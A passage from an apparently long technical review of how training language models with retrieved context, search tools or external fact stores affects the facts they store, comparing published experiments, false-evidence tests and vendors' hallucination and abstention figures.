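where "inf" means the lowest value achievable by any way of setting the weights and predicting from them. In words, the frontier is the least that the weights must hold about the task if the model is to keep its average error at or below ρ with a context of size k. For any longer context m,

F_m(ρ) ≤ F_k(ρ).

Any model that meets the error limit with k tokens of context can also meet it with m tokens that include those k, because it can ignore the rest and make the same predictions. Its weights hold the same information as before. Every solution that works with k tokens therefore also works with m, so the minimum information the weights must hold cannot rise with the longer context.

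This result shows that a model can store less, not that it must. The minimum may not change as the context grows, and the proof doesn't show that training ends up near the minimum, so a model could read every biography and still store all 7,000 bits.

In a small experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training with more worked examples in the context made models rely more on context in some tasks but not others. They trained models of up to 7.5 million parameters on four rule-based tasks, varying the number of examples, and then tested them with examples that followed either the right rule or a wrong one. On operations on binary strings and on letter strings, models trained with more examples were more sensitive to whether the test examples were right. This sensitivity did not change on digit arithmetic, and it changed on a simple cipher only at the longest context. They suggest that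 a model comes to rely on context when doing so is easier to learn than the rule itself. They used the average size of the gradient, the adjustment that training calls for at each step, as a rough gauge of difficulty. It fell significantly with more examples only in the two tasks where reliance grew.

### Pretraining with longer windows

Uzunoglu and colleagues then looked for the effect in ordinary text. They pretrained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on long books from Project Gutenberg. At each model size, they varied only the window, the length of text a model sees at once, using seven settings from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every model read 10 billion tokens in the same number of steps. They tested the models on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text. At all four model sizes, scores rose as the window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then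 fell. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of around 8,192 tokens.

In a control experiment, the researchers filled the long windows with unrelated 512-token chunks from different books. Both the improvement and the decline disappeared, so length alone did not cause them. The pattern also held with two other ways of encoding token positions.

It is less clear whether the decline reflects less stored knowledge. The best window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test item. For example, it was 512 tokens for a test whose items averaged 28 tokens, and 8,192 for one whose items averaged 504. Some of the decline may therefore come from too little practice with short inputs. The control does not rule this out, because a model trained on unrelated chunks also practises predicting from short stretches of useful text. In addition, many of the multiple-choice questions test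 common sense rather than recall of particular facts.

The long-window versions of two published model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, did significantly worse than their short-window versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. But the long-window versions had also received further training, so the window was not the only difference.

### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled relevance directly when they fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight very short documents written by another language model. None, four or all eight were relevant and supported the correct answer, and the rest were about an unrelated subject. They then tested each model on new questions with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that steered towards a wrong one, and with no documents.

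Relevant documents in training made the models better at using good documents and easier to mislead with bad ones. Going from zero to eight relevant documents raised the 14B model's accuracy with supporting documents from 86.3% to 89.8%, and lowered its accuracy with conflicting documents from 43.0% to 28.5%. For the 0.6B model, the first figure rose from 47.7% to 73.8% and the second fell from 25.6% to 8.9%. With no documents, average accuracy over the four subjects was as follows:

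| Qwen3 model | Before fine-tuning (%) | 0 relevant (%) | 4 relevant (%) | 8 relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| 14B | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |

At every model size, training with more relevant documents led to lower accuracy when the model was tested without them, though the trend was not statistically significant for the 8B model. Compared with its score before fine-tuning, the 4B model gained 4.4 points from training with irrelevant documents and lost 0.9 from training with eight relevant ones, so most of the gap is improvement that the relevant documents prevented. For the 14B model, most of the gap is a decline from 63.5% before fine-tuning to 58.4% after it.

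The paradox does not easily explain that decline. The test questions were new, so the model had no chance to store their answers during fine-tuning. Most of what it knew about them must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning either damaged that knowledge or made it harder to retrieve.

A model that always had eight documents in training might retain knowledge but use it only when eight documents are present. To check for this, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the test with eight irrelevant documents in the context. The models trained on relevant documents scored within half a point of their earlier results, which the researchers take as evidence that these models had stored less. This rules out a simple dependence on format, but the answers might still come back after a short round of retraining without documents, which would be a stronger test.

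### The shift from feed-forward layers to attention

Each layer in these models has two main parts. Attention lets the model use information from other tokens in the context. The feed-forward network processes each token's representation separately, and earlier research links it to stored facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared how hard training pushed on each part:

ratio = average gradient size in feed-forward networks / average gradient size in attention.

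The ratio was lower in fine-tuning on eight relevant documents than in fine-tuning on questions alone for all 20 combinations of five model sizes and four subjects, and the difference was significant in 19. In pretraining, the ratio fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 each time the window doubled. Informative context thus shifted the balance of training away from the part of the model associated with stored facts and towards the part that reads the context.

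The ratio does not measure stored knowledge, and it would also fall if only the attention gradients grew. In a follow-up experiment that is more informative about cause, the researchers fine-tuned three of the smaller models on eight relevant documents, changing only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights. The attention-only models scored 2.2 to 9.0 points higher than the feed-forward-only models with supporting documents and 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with conflicting ones. With no documents they scored 1.9 to 2.9 points lower, a significant difference only for the 4B model. Which weights were trained therefore had a large effect on how far the models followed documents and a smaller effect on what they could answer without them.

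### Instruction tuning can push the other way

Training with relevant context does not always make models depend on it. Many examples in instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to follow requests, include a text to work from. Yet Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that reliance on context first rose and then fell during this stage. They tested models on knowledge conflicts, such as altered biographies of real people and passages about invented world events, and measured how often the models gave the answer in the context. For Llama2-7B, this rate rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning and then dropped to around 35%. Its average score on standard tests kept improving long after the drop began. The pattern appeared in three model families and with three instruction datasets.

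The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting was unlikely to explain the drop that followed. Removing training facts that overlapped with the test did not prevent the drop, and neither did training only on examples that came with a context.

Goyal and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of example. If the text says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question is which instrument Emmy played, the model needs the text because it has learned nothing about Emmy. They call this kind of example context-critical. If the text and question are about Einstein, the model may have already learned the answer, and the text only repeats it.

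With the usual training loss, the push towards a right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein, the pushes are 0.95 and 0.40, so the Emmy examples dominate and the model learns to read the context. Later, p might be 0.95 for Emmy and 0.80 for Einstein. The pushes are then 0.05 and 0.20, so the Einstein examples dominate. The model can improve on those by relying more on its own knowledge, which makes it rely less on the context when the two conflict.

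The mix of examples may also explain why Uzunoglu and colleagues found the opposite. When all eight documents were relevant, each one supported the right answer, and the models often could not answer without them, so reading the documents kept helping. Training length is unlikely to be the reason, since those models went through their data five times and still relied heavily on context at the end.

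If this explanation is right, models that know more should become less dependent, because fewer of the examples are context-critical for them. The Qwen3 results are consistent with that. Going from zero to eight relevant documents widened the gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with conflicting ones by 42.8 points for the 0.6B model and 18.0 points for the 14B model. But the larger model had less room to improve with supporting documents. Training one model on both mixtures would be a more direct test.

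The inversion probably reflects a change in how much weight the model gave to the context and to its own knowledge, both of which were still available. Reliance on context doubled and then fell most of the way back within a short stretch of training, while the average score on standard tests, including one of general knowledge, rose. The model is unlikely to have lost and relearned its facts in that time.

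### Mixing successful and failed searches

The mix of examples also suggests a remedy, which is to omit the source from some of the examples about each fact. In the birth-year example, suppose the biography accompanies every question about 600 of the people and never appears for the other 400. To answer every question correctly, the model then has to store only 400 × 7 = 2,800 bits. If the biography is sometimes missing for each person, the model has to store all 7,000 bits.

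*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) tested almost this situation. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on questions about two technical manuals published in 2024, after the model's pretraining, so the material was new to it. For one manual, the training questions on chapters 4 and 5 always came with a relevant passage, and those on chapters 1 to 3 always came with irrelevant ones. The researchers scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words it contained.

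When retrieval failed in testing, the model scored 68.1% on chapters 4 and 5, while a model trained on a random mixture of retrieval successes and failures scored 75.0%. On chapters 1 to 3, the two models did about equally well when retrieval failed, but when it succeeded the first model scored 76.0% and the second 79.9%. The first model had learned to rely on passages for some chapters and to ignore them for others. The manuals were new, so it more likely scored low on chapters 4 and 5 because it never stored the facts well than because it lost them.

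Mixing made less difference in another comparison. Bhushan and colleagues added it to RAFT, an existing method that trains on each question with either only successful or only failed retrieval. Training on every question both ways raised the score on failed retrievals by 2.2 points for one manual and 0.2 for the other. When two language models judged the same answers, one model's scores improved by about 4 points for each manual and the other's did not improve.

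Varied wording helped much more. The full method, which also includes practice on general questions and a label naming the subject, scored 73.4% and 75.9% when retrieval failed, compared with 67.0% and 70.0% for RAFT. Without the reworded answers, its score on the first manual fell from 73.4% to 65.8%. Removing the relevant page some of the time encourages the model to store a fact, but how well it stores the fact seems to depend more on training with several wordings of it.

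### REDSearcher without its tools

In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter search agent on a mixture heavily weighted towards searching. They discarded any training questions that a language model could answer without tools. They also rewrote some facts so that only a tool could supply them, for example by replacing a city's name with its driving distance from another place. Goyal and colleagues draw a similar distinction between questions about Einstein, which a model can answer from its own knowledge, and questions about Emmy, which require an outside source.

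With tools, REDSearcher did well for its size, scoring 80.1 on GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks. Without tools, it scored lowest of the systems that Chu and colleagues compared. They say this is consistent with less reliance on memorized facts, or with less overlap between its training data and the test questions. They think the other systems' high scores without tools can make those systems look better at searching than they are, and that the improvement from adding tools measures search ability better.

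That is a reasonable way to measure search, but it treats a low tool-free score as harmless. A low score could mean that the model lost knowledge during search training, that it kept its knowledge but had little practice answering alone, or that it knew fewer of these facts to begin with. The improvement from tools is also a flawed measure, because it grows when the tool-free score falls. To find out what training did to REDSearcher's knowledge, a tester would need to compare its tool-free score with that of the model it started from, and then try to recover any missing knowledge.

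## What happens when a model is built to store few facts?

The drawbacks of source dependence are easier to judge in models that have it from the start of pretraining. Researchers usually compare such a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same documents, so the two differ mainly in design.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

One way to stop a model from learning facts about people and places is to remove their names from the training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used name-recognition software to replace names with placeholders made of a type and a code, so a sentence about Einstein's birth might become "PERSON184 was born in 1879". PERSON184 stands for Einstein throughout that document but may stand for someone else in the next. The model can therefore learn to follow a person through a text, but not that Einstein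 was born in 1879. At test time, the software masks names in the question and the passages in the same way, then puts the real name back into the answer. The masking is imperfect because the software missed 10–13% of names and some descriptions identify a person without naming them.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, kept the names and moved the facts into a database. They called the result an LMLM, which now stands for "limited memory language model". An existing language model first went through Wikipedia and inserted a lookup before each simple fact. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" became this sequence:

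1. the opening words, "Napoleon was born on"
2. a lookup for the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date"
3. the value that the database returns, "August 15, 1769"
4. the rest of the original sentence, "August 15, 1769"

The training loss is

loss = − Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

where the sum leaves out the returned value. Training therefore never pushes the model to produce the date in step 3. It does push the model to produce the date in step 4, but by then the model can copy it, so memorising it brings almost no benefit. The database holds 54.6 million facts, and deleting an entry removes that fact without retraining.

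Many facts do not fit the pattern of an entity and a relation. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written lookup with a vector. When the model produces a marker meaning that a fact comes next, the software takes the model's internal state at that point, which is a list of numbers, and uses it to search the store. The best match comes back as readable text. To teach the model to produce useful vectors, the researchers paired each fact with a question that it answers. If f is the vector at the marker and q₁, q₂ and so on are the vectors of the questions in the same training batch, then

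match(f, qᵢ) = exp(f · qᵢ / 0.07) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / 0.07).

Training pushes this value towards 1 for the right question. Because the divisor is small, a question whose inner product with f is 0.1 higher gets about four times the weight. A store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and adding educational web pages raises that to 2.2 billion.

QueryLM, the model in *Search From the Start*, has no special store. It learns to use an ordinary search engine, from training text that already contains searches:

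1. An annotating model marks the places in each document where a search could help predict what follows. It writes each query from the preceding text only, to avoid giving away the answer.
2. A search engine runs the query on 134 million web documents, and a program keeps the sentences that share the most words with the query.
3. A filter drops results that have too little in common with the next part of the document.
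4. QueryLM trains on the documents and the queries. The loss skips the search results, as it does in Search-R1.

Placeholders make most facts about named things impossible to learn. LMLM, Co-LMLM and QueryLM leave the facts in the training text and only reduce the benefit of memorising them, so these models should keep more knowledge.

### Accuracy with a source

Cohen and colleagues gave a knowledgeless model and an ordinary one the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens. The knowledgeless model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and 63.4 on TriviaQA, while the ordinary one scored 35.7 and 52.8. The knowledgeless model also abstained more often, on 19% of Natural Questions compared with 11%. The knowledgeless model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 8.3 percentage points, compared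 with 11.5 for the ordinary model.

Some of this gain may come from masking names at test time. If the question is where PERSON184 was born, the placeholders show the model which words in the passages are places, which the ordinary model isn't told. Cohen and colleagues also tested the knowledgeless model with the real names. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, still above the 87.5 of the best ordinary model in their main comparison. They report no such test on Natural Questions, where the placeholders would probably help more because the answer is often a name.

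Lack of knowledge alone doesn't seem to produce the gain. Replacing names with random names of the same type, which also hides the true facts, raised the score on Natural Questions only from 35.7 to 38.1. Consistent placeholders let a model practise tracking one person through a document, which random names probably do not.

The models with a fact store also improved a lot. In the table below, the biography score is the share of a generated biography's statements that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence, and the PopQA questions are about obscure subjects.

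| Model | Test | Ordinary model (%) | With store (%) | Store switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M | Biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, 382M | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | Biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

On biographies, the LMLM came close to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0%. But the ordinary models in the table had no external source. When Feldman and colleagues gave their ordinary model four Wikipedia passages per question, it overtook Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5%) and T-REx (86.4%), but reached only 33.9% on PopQA, well below Co-LMLM. For a model this small, a dedicated store has a clear advantage on obscure facts, while ordinary retrieval can do as well or better elsewhere.

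Co-LMLM also makes too few lookups, whereas Search-R1 makes too many. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised Co-LMLM's TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3%. On PopQA, it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

The QueryLM researchers tested their models with a commercial web search service and averaged the scores over eight question sets. Before any fine-tuning, QueryLM with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.3%, while ordinary models scored 18.6% at the same size and 23.9% at 3.3 billion parameters. The larger ordinary model had used about five times as much computation as the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM. The paper describes it as matched in computation, which refers to a QueryLM of the same size as the larger model.

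Part of that lead comes from familiarity with the format, since the ordinary models had never seen search results in the middle of a text. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on many search examples, the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM scored 36.0% and the 3.3-billion-parameter ordinary model scored 36.9%, a difference within the margin of error. With a more usual fine-tuning mixture, they scored 27.8% and 27.5%, so QueryLM still matched a model more than twice its size, which is a substantial gain.

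The advantage looks smaller in larger models. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, QueryLM led the ordinary model of the same size by 12.1 points at 360 million parameters (in a version trained only on Wikipedia) and by 2.5 points at 3.3 billion. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts and false assumptions, the two kinds of model scored about the same at every size tested. No one has published a model with any of these designs at the scale of a leading commercial model. A model that large can store far more facts and is already better at reading passages, so it may have less to gain.

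### Recall without a source

Switching off the store affects some kinds of recall more than others. On TriviaQA, Co-LMLM scored about half as high as the ordinary model, and on T-REx both store-based models scored well below their ordinary counterparts. On biographies, the LMLM did only slightly worse than the ordinary model, and Co-LMLM did better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

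The knowledgeless models lost much more. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.9% on two closed-book tests, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary one. Masked names complicate this result too, because no model can say where PERSON184 was born without a passage. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because an ordinary model trained further on masked text still averaged 28.5% on the same tests, so the questions must have been answerable.

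QueryLM recalled slightly fewer facts than an ordinary model at first, and fine-tuning widened the gap. Before fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM answered 14.6% of questions correctly without search, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary model. Some of that difference may come from QueryLM training on less ordinary text, because search results made up more than a third of the tokens it processed. After search-heavy fine-tuning, QueryLM scored 5.0% and the ordinary model 15.4%. The two still performed about equally on general language tests, so QueryLM mostly lost accuracy on factual questions.

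The second drop looks more like the model failing to use facts it still stores than losing them. Fine-tuning made only 33 updates to the weights, which is very little training to erase two-thirds of the facts a model could recall. The prompts also went from four worked examples to none, but the ordinary model lost only 1.3 points with the same change. QueryLM seems to have learned to search when asked a question, and to answer poorly when it can't search.

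### Training on ideal evidence

A smaller experiment with QueryLM shows how the quality of the evidence during training affects what the model can do without it. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

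The researchers trained several 360-million-parameter models on Wikipedia. For one of them, a language model wrote each "search result" from the training document, so that it contained the fact being searched for. With this ideal evidence in its context, the trained model had a perplexity of 5.03 on new documents. Without evidence, its perplexity was 10.17, compared with 7.57 for an ordinary model. That means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 10% without evidence, while the ordinary model gave it 13%.

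The standard QueryLM is the fairest comparison because it trained on the same documents and queries and differed only in the text of the results. Its perplexity without evidence was 7.96, so most of the rise from 7.57 to 10.17 comes from making the evidence ideal and little from adding searches. This fits the argument by Uzunoglu and colleagues that training does less to make a model store what its context already provides. However, perplexity covers every token, not only those that state facts, and the model trained on ideal evidence also did worse on general language tests, so it may have lost some general language ability as well as facts.

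Real searches did not make up for the loss, because the model had learned to rely on a kind of evidence that a real search engine rarely supplies. When it wrote its own queries and read real results, its perplexity was 10.07, almost as bad as with no evidence. With search, it answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the standard QueryLM.

### When the evidence is false

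Following the evidence closely helps a model when the evidence is true but misleads it otherwise. A model with few stored facts often has nothing to compare the evidence with, so it cannot recognize false evidence unless the text itself contains signs of the error.

To measure the effect, the QueryLM researchers took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another language model rewrite the evidence to support a wrong value. In one example, the altered text gave Einstein's birth year as 1889. They then computed

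margin = log P(true value) − log P(false value).

A positive margin means that the model rates the true value as more probable than the false one, and exp(margin) is the ratio of their probabilities. Training made the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM more responsive to both true and false evidence. After search fine-tuning, its average margin with true evidence was 0.82, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. With false evidence, the average margin was −1.47 for QueryLM and −0.82 for the ordinary model, which means that QueryLM typically rated the false value 4.3 times as probable as the true one, while the ordinary model rated it 2.3 times as probable.

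QueryLM was easier to mislead than an ordinary model that received the evidence at the start of the text, but only after both models had the same search fine-tuning. Pretraining alone therefore did not cause the difference. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency that QueryLM already had.

The test is also a poor measure of QueryLM's override rate, because both 1.4-billion-parameter models had little knowledge to override for most of these facts. When given no evidence, they preferred the true values only slightly, by a ratio of about 1.2 or 1.3 to 1.

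Cohen and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. When they added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence, the ordinary model's score fell from 91.2 to 78.5, while the knowledgeless model's fell only from 92.0 to 82.6. But the original evidence was still there, so the model could succeed by picking the right sentences. In the QueryLM test, the false version had replaced the true one. A knowledgeless model given only the statement that PERSON184 was born in 1889 has nothing to check that date against.

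Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 wrong. The store had returned the wrong fact in 32 of those cases, the model had not looked up the right thing in 12, and it had misused a correct fact in only one. Asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then text about a photography magazine. It read both accurately, so it gave the cinematographer's name as its answer and went on to describe *The Photo* as a magazine published in Québec.

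Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence is true and on how much the model would otherwise know. The Qwen3 results of Uzunoglu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Training on eight relevant documents, compared with none, raised the 0.6B model's accuracy by 26.1 points when the test documents were right and lowered it by 16.7 when they were wrong. If a share t of questions comes with correct documents, the training pays off when

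26.1 × t > 16.7 × (1 − t),

which means when t exceeds 39%. The 14B model gained 3.5 points and lost 14.5, so its documents would have to be right for more than 81% of questions. The estimate assumes that all the documents for a question agree, which real search results often do not. Even so, source dependence looks like a much better bargain for a small model, which has little knowledge to give up.

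### Using sources without giving up facts

Cohen and colleagues also varied the amount of masking across models with 1.7 billion parameters. The results show how closely the gain with passages is tied to the loss without them.

| Names masked in pretraining | With passages (%) | Closed-book (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three-quarters | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All that the software found | 48.1 | 2.9 |
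| None at first, then all in further training | 46.8 | 28.5 |

Masking half the names lowered recall by 13.2 points and raised the score with passages by only 1.4. The last row shows a much better tradeoff. An ordinary model trained further on masked text gained 3.7 of the 5 points that full masking gained, and its recall fell by only 5.6 points instead of 31.2. The further training itself may account for some of that improvement, but the result suggests that a model can learn to read evidence well while keeping most of the facts it has stored.

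QueryLM also tests a compromise, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained with at most two searches per document, chosen because their results overlapped most with the text that followed. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model scored 32.5% with search, compared with 33.7% for the full QueryLM and 27.5% for the ordinary model. Its average on general language tests was within 0.2 points of the ordinary model's, while the full QueryLM was 2.2 points behind. The paper gives no closed-book factual score for this version. In the 360-million-parameter experiment, the same limit on searches lowered perplexity without evidence only slightly, from 7.96 to 7.94, so fewer searches may not lead the model to store more facts.

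## Do the models in public use rely on memory or on search?

Models in public use rely on both, and the published evidence does not show that the leading ones are losing stored knowledge. The best closed-book scores have risen quickly since late 2025. Models' willingness to answer when unsure has changed less steadily, as some new models decline far more questions than their predecessors did and others decline fewer.

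The evidence is indirect. OpenAI, for example, reports how often its models make errors with browsing on and off, but not how often they browse for facts they could have recalled. Its figures therefore can't give a tool overuse rate like the 27.6% for Search-R1.

### Errors with browsing on and off

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they trained and tested it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but that many requests from outside developers' software use no browsing tool. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 both to browse well and to make fewer errors when answering from memory.

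To test long answers, OpenAI used prompts from two public sets. LongFact asks for detailed responses about a concept or about a specific object, such as a person or place, and FActScore asks for biographies. An older reasoning model, o3, listed the factual claims in each response and checked them on the web. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of claims that were wrong:

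| Prompts | o3, off (%) | o3, on (%) | gpt-5-thinking, off (%) | gpt-5-thinking, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with web access. Browsing removed about three-quarters of both models' errors in biographies. This lowered the error rate by 18.5 percentage points for o3 but only 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking, so the newer model had much less to gain from looking things up.

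OpenAI also tested both models without the web on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and o3 answered 54%, which suggests that gpt-5-thinking didn't know many more facts. In a biography, a model chooses which details to mention, so it can avoid errors by leaving out those it is unsure of. That probably explains much of the improvement.

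Leaving out doubtful details could also make answers less informative, but the loss seems small. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts that resemble real conversations. On these, o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response and gpt-5-thinking made 7.2, while 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's were incorrect. That works out at roughly 1.1 and 0.3 incorrect claims per response, respectively.

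Accounts of OpenAI's later tests suggest that its models became more accurate when answering from memory. In *GPT‑5.2*, stephenvantran (2025) gives hallucination rates, apparently without browsing, of 16.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. With browsing, 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% of their responses, respectively, contained a major error, according to Aigazine. If both sets of figures use the same measure, turning browsing off raised the error rate by 9.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5.1 for GPT-5.2. AI Tool Briefing's *GPT-5.3 Instant Review* says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model, produced fewer hallucinations than GPT-5.2 Instant, by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it.

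Models still do some tasks badly without search. In a test of literature reviews, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. It fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o, an older model. Citations are well suited to search because they combine several exact details that may appear together in few documents.

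### Correct, wrong and declined answers

A model's error rate can fall because the model has stored more facts or because it guesses less often. To tell which happened, a tester needs the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines in a closed-book test.

SimpleQA provides all three, but some of its reference answers are wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Wrong reference answers matter less when two models answer the same questions, because they affect both.

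*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The model being tested has no tools and is instructed that it is better to say it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, than to give a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

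The term "hallucination rate" needs care because it has a different meaning in each of these tests. In OpenAI's tests of long answers, it is the share of claims that are wrong. In its SimpleQA results, it is the share of all questions answered wrongly. In AA-Omniscience, the questions answered correctly drop out of the denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

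The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it doesn't answer correctly. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 0.81 × 61% = 49% of all questions wrongly.

The table compares four pairs of successive models on this common basis. The AA-Omniscience results for Gemini come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), and those for Claude come from the firm's review of Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The last column includes a few partially correct answers on AA-Omniscience. The row for Gemini 3 Pro is approximate because it assumes the model was as accurate as its successor, and the firm calls their accuracy comparable.

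| Test | Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 |

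The first pair shows that a model can attempt far fewer questions without losing much knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, attempted 48%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 24% to 22%. If the newer model had declined questions at random, that share would have fallen to about 12%, so the questions it declined were mostly ones that o4-mini got wrong. The two-point drop could be lost knowledge, correct answers that the model withheld, or noise.

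Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, shows the same change. It gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and about as many correct ones. But Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions from memory than Fable 5, and its shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by about two points.

A model that abstains more often uses its stored knowledge less readily, which is one form of source dependence. In these pairs, though, most of the answers the models stopped giving were wrong. If a model with a search tool searches only on the questions it would otherwise decline, it will search where its own knowledge is weakest. None of these tests measures whether models search this way.

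### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that training to predict text would produce some errors even if the text contained none. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Their analysis also covers models that search.

They attribute the persistence of these errors partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly then expects 0.05 points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. If p is the probability of being right, a guess earns

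p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p > k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of half a point, the chance must exceed one in three, and with a penalty of a full point it must exceed one half. The main AA-Omniscience score uses the full point, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose a model attempts a hard question five times under GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. It guesses four times, once correctly, and says "I don't know" the fifth time. With ordinary grading, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2, and the three wrong guesses and the "I don't know" reply get −0.5 each, so training makes that reply less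 probable. If wrong answers lose a point, the rewards are 1, −1, −1, −1 and 0. The correct guess then gets +1.75, the wrong ones −0.75 each and the "I don't know" reply +0.5, so training makes that reply more probable.

Developers can also teach abstention with worked examples. They sample a model's answers to many questions, then train it to say that it doesn't know when asked the questions it usually gets wrong. AdaSearch labels questions in nearly the same way but has the model search instead. For a related purpose, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, sometimes because it had disabled the browsing tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI does not describe the reward it used for factual questions.

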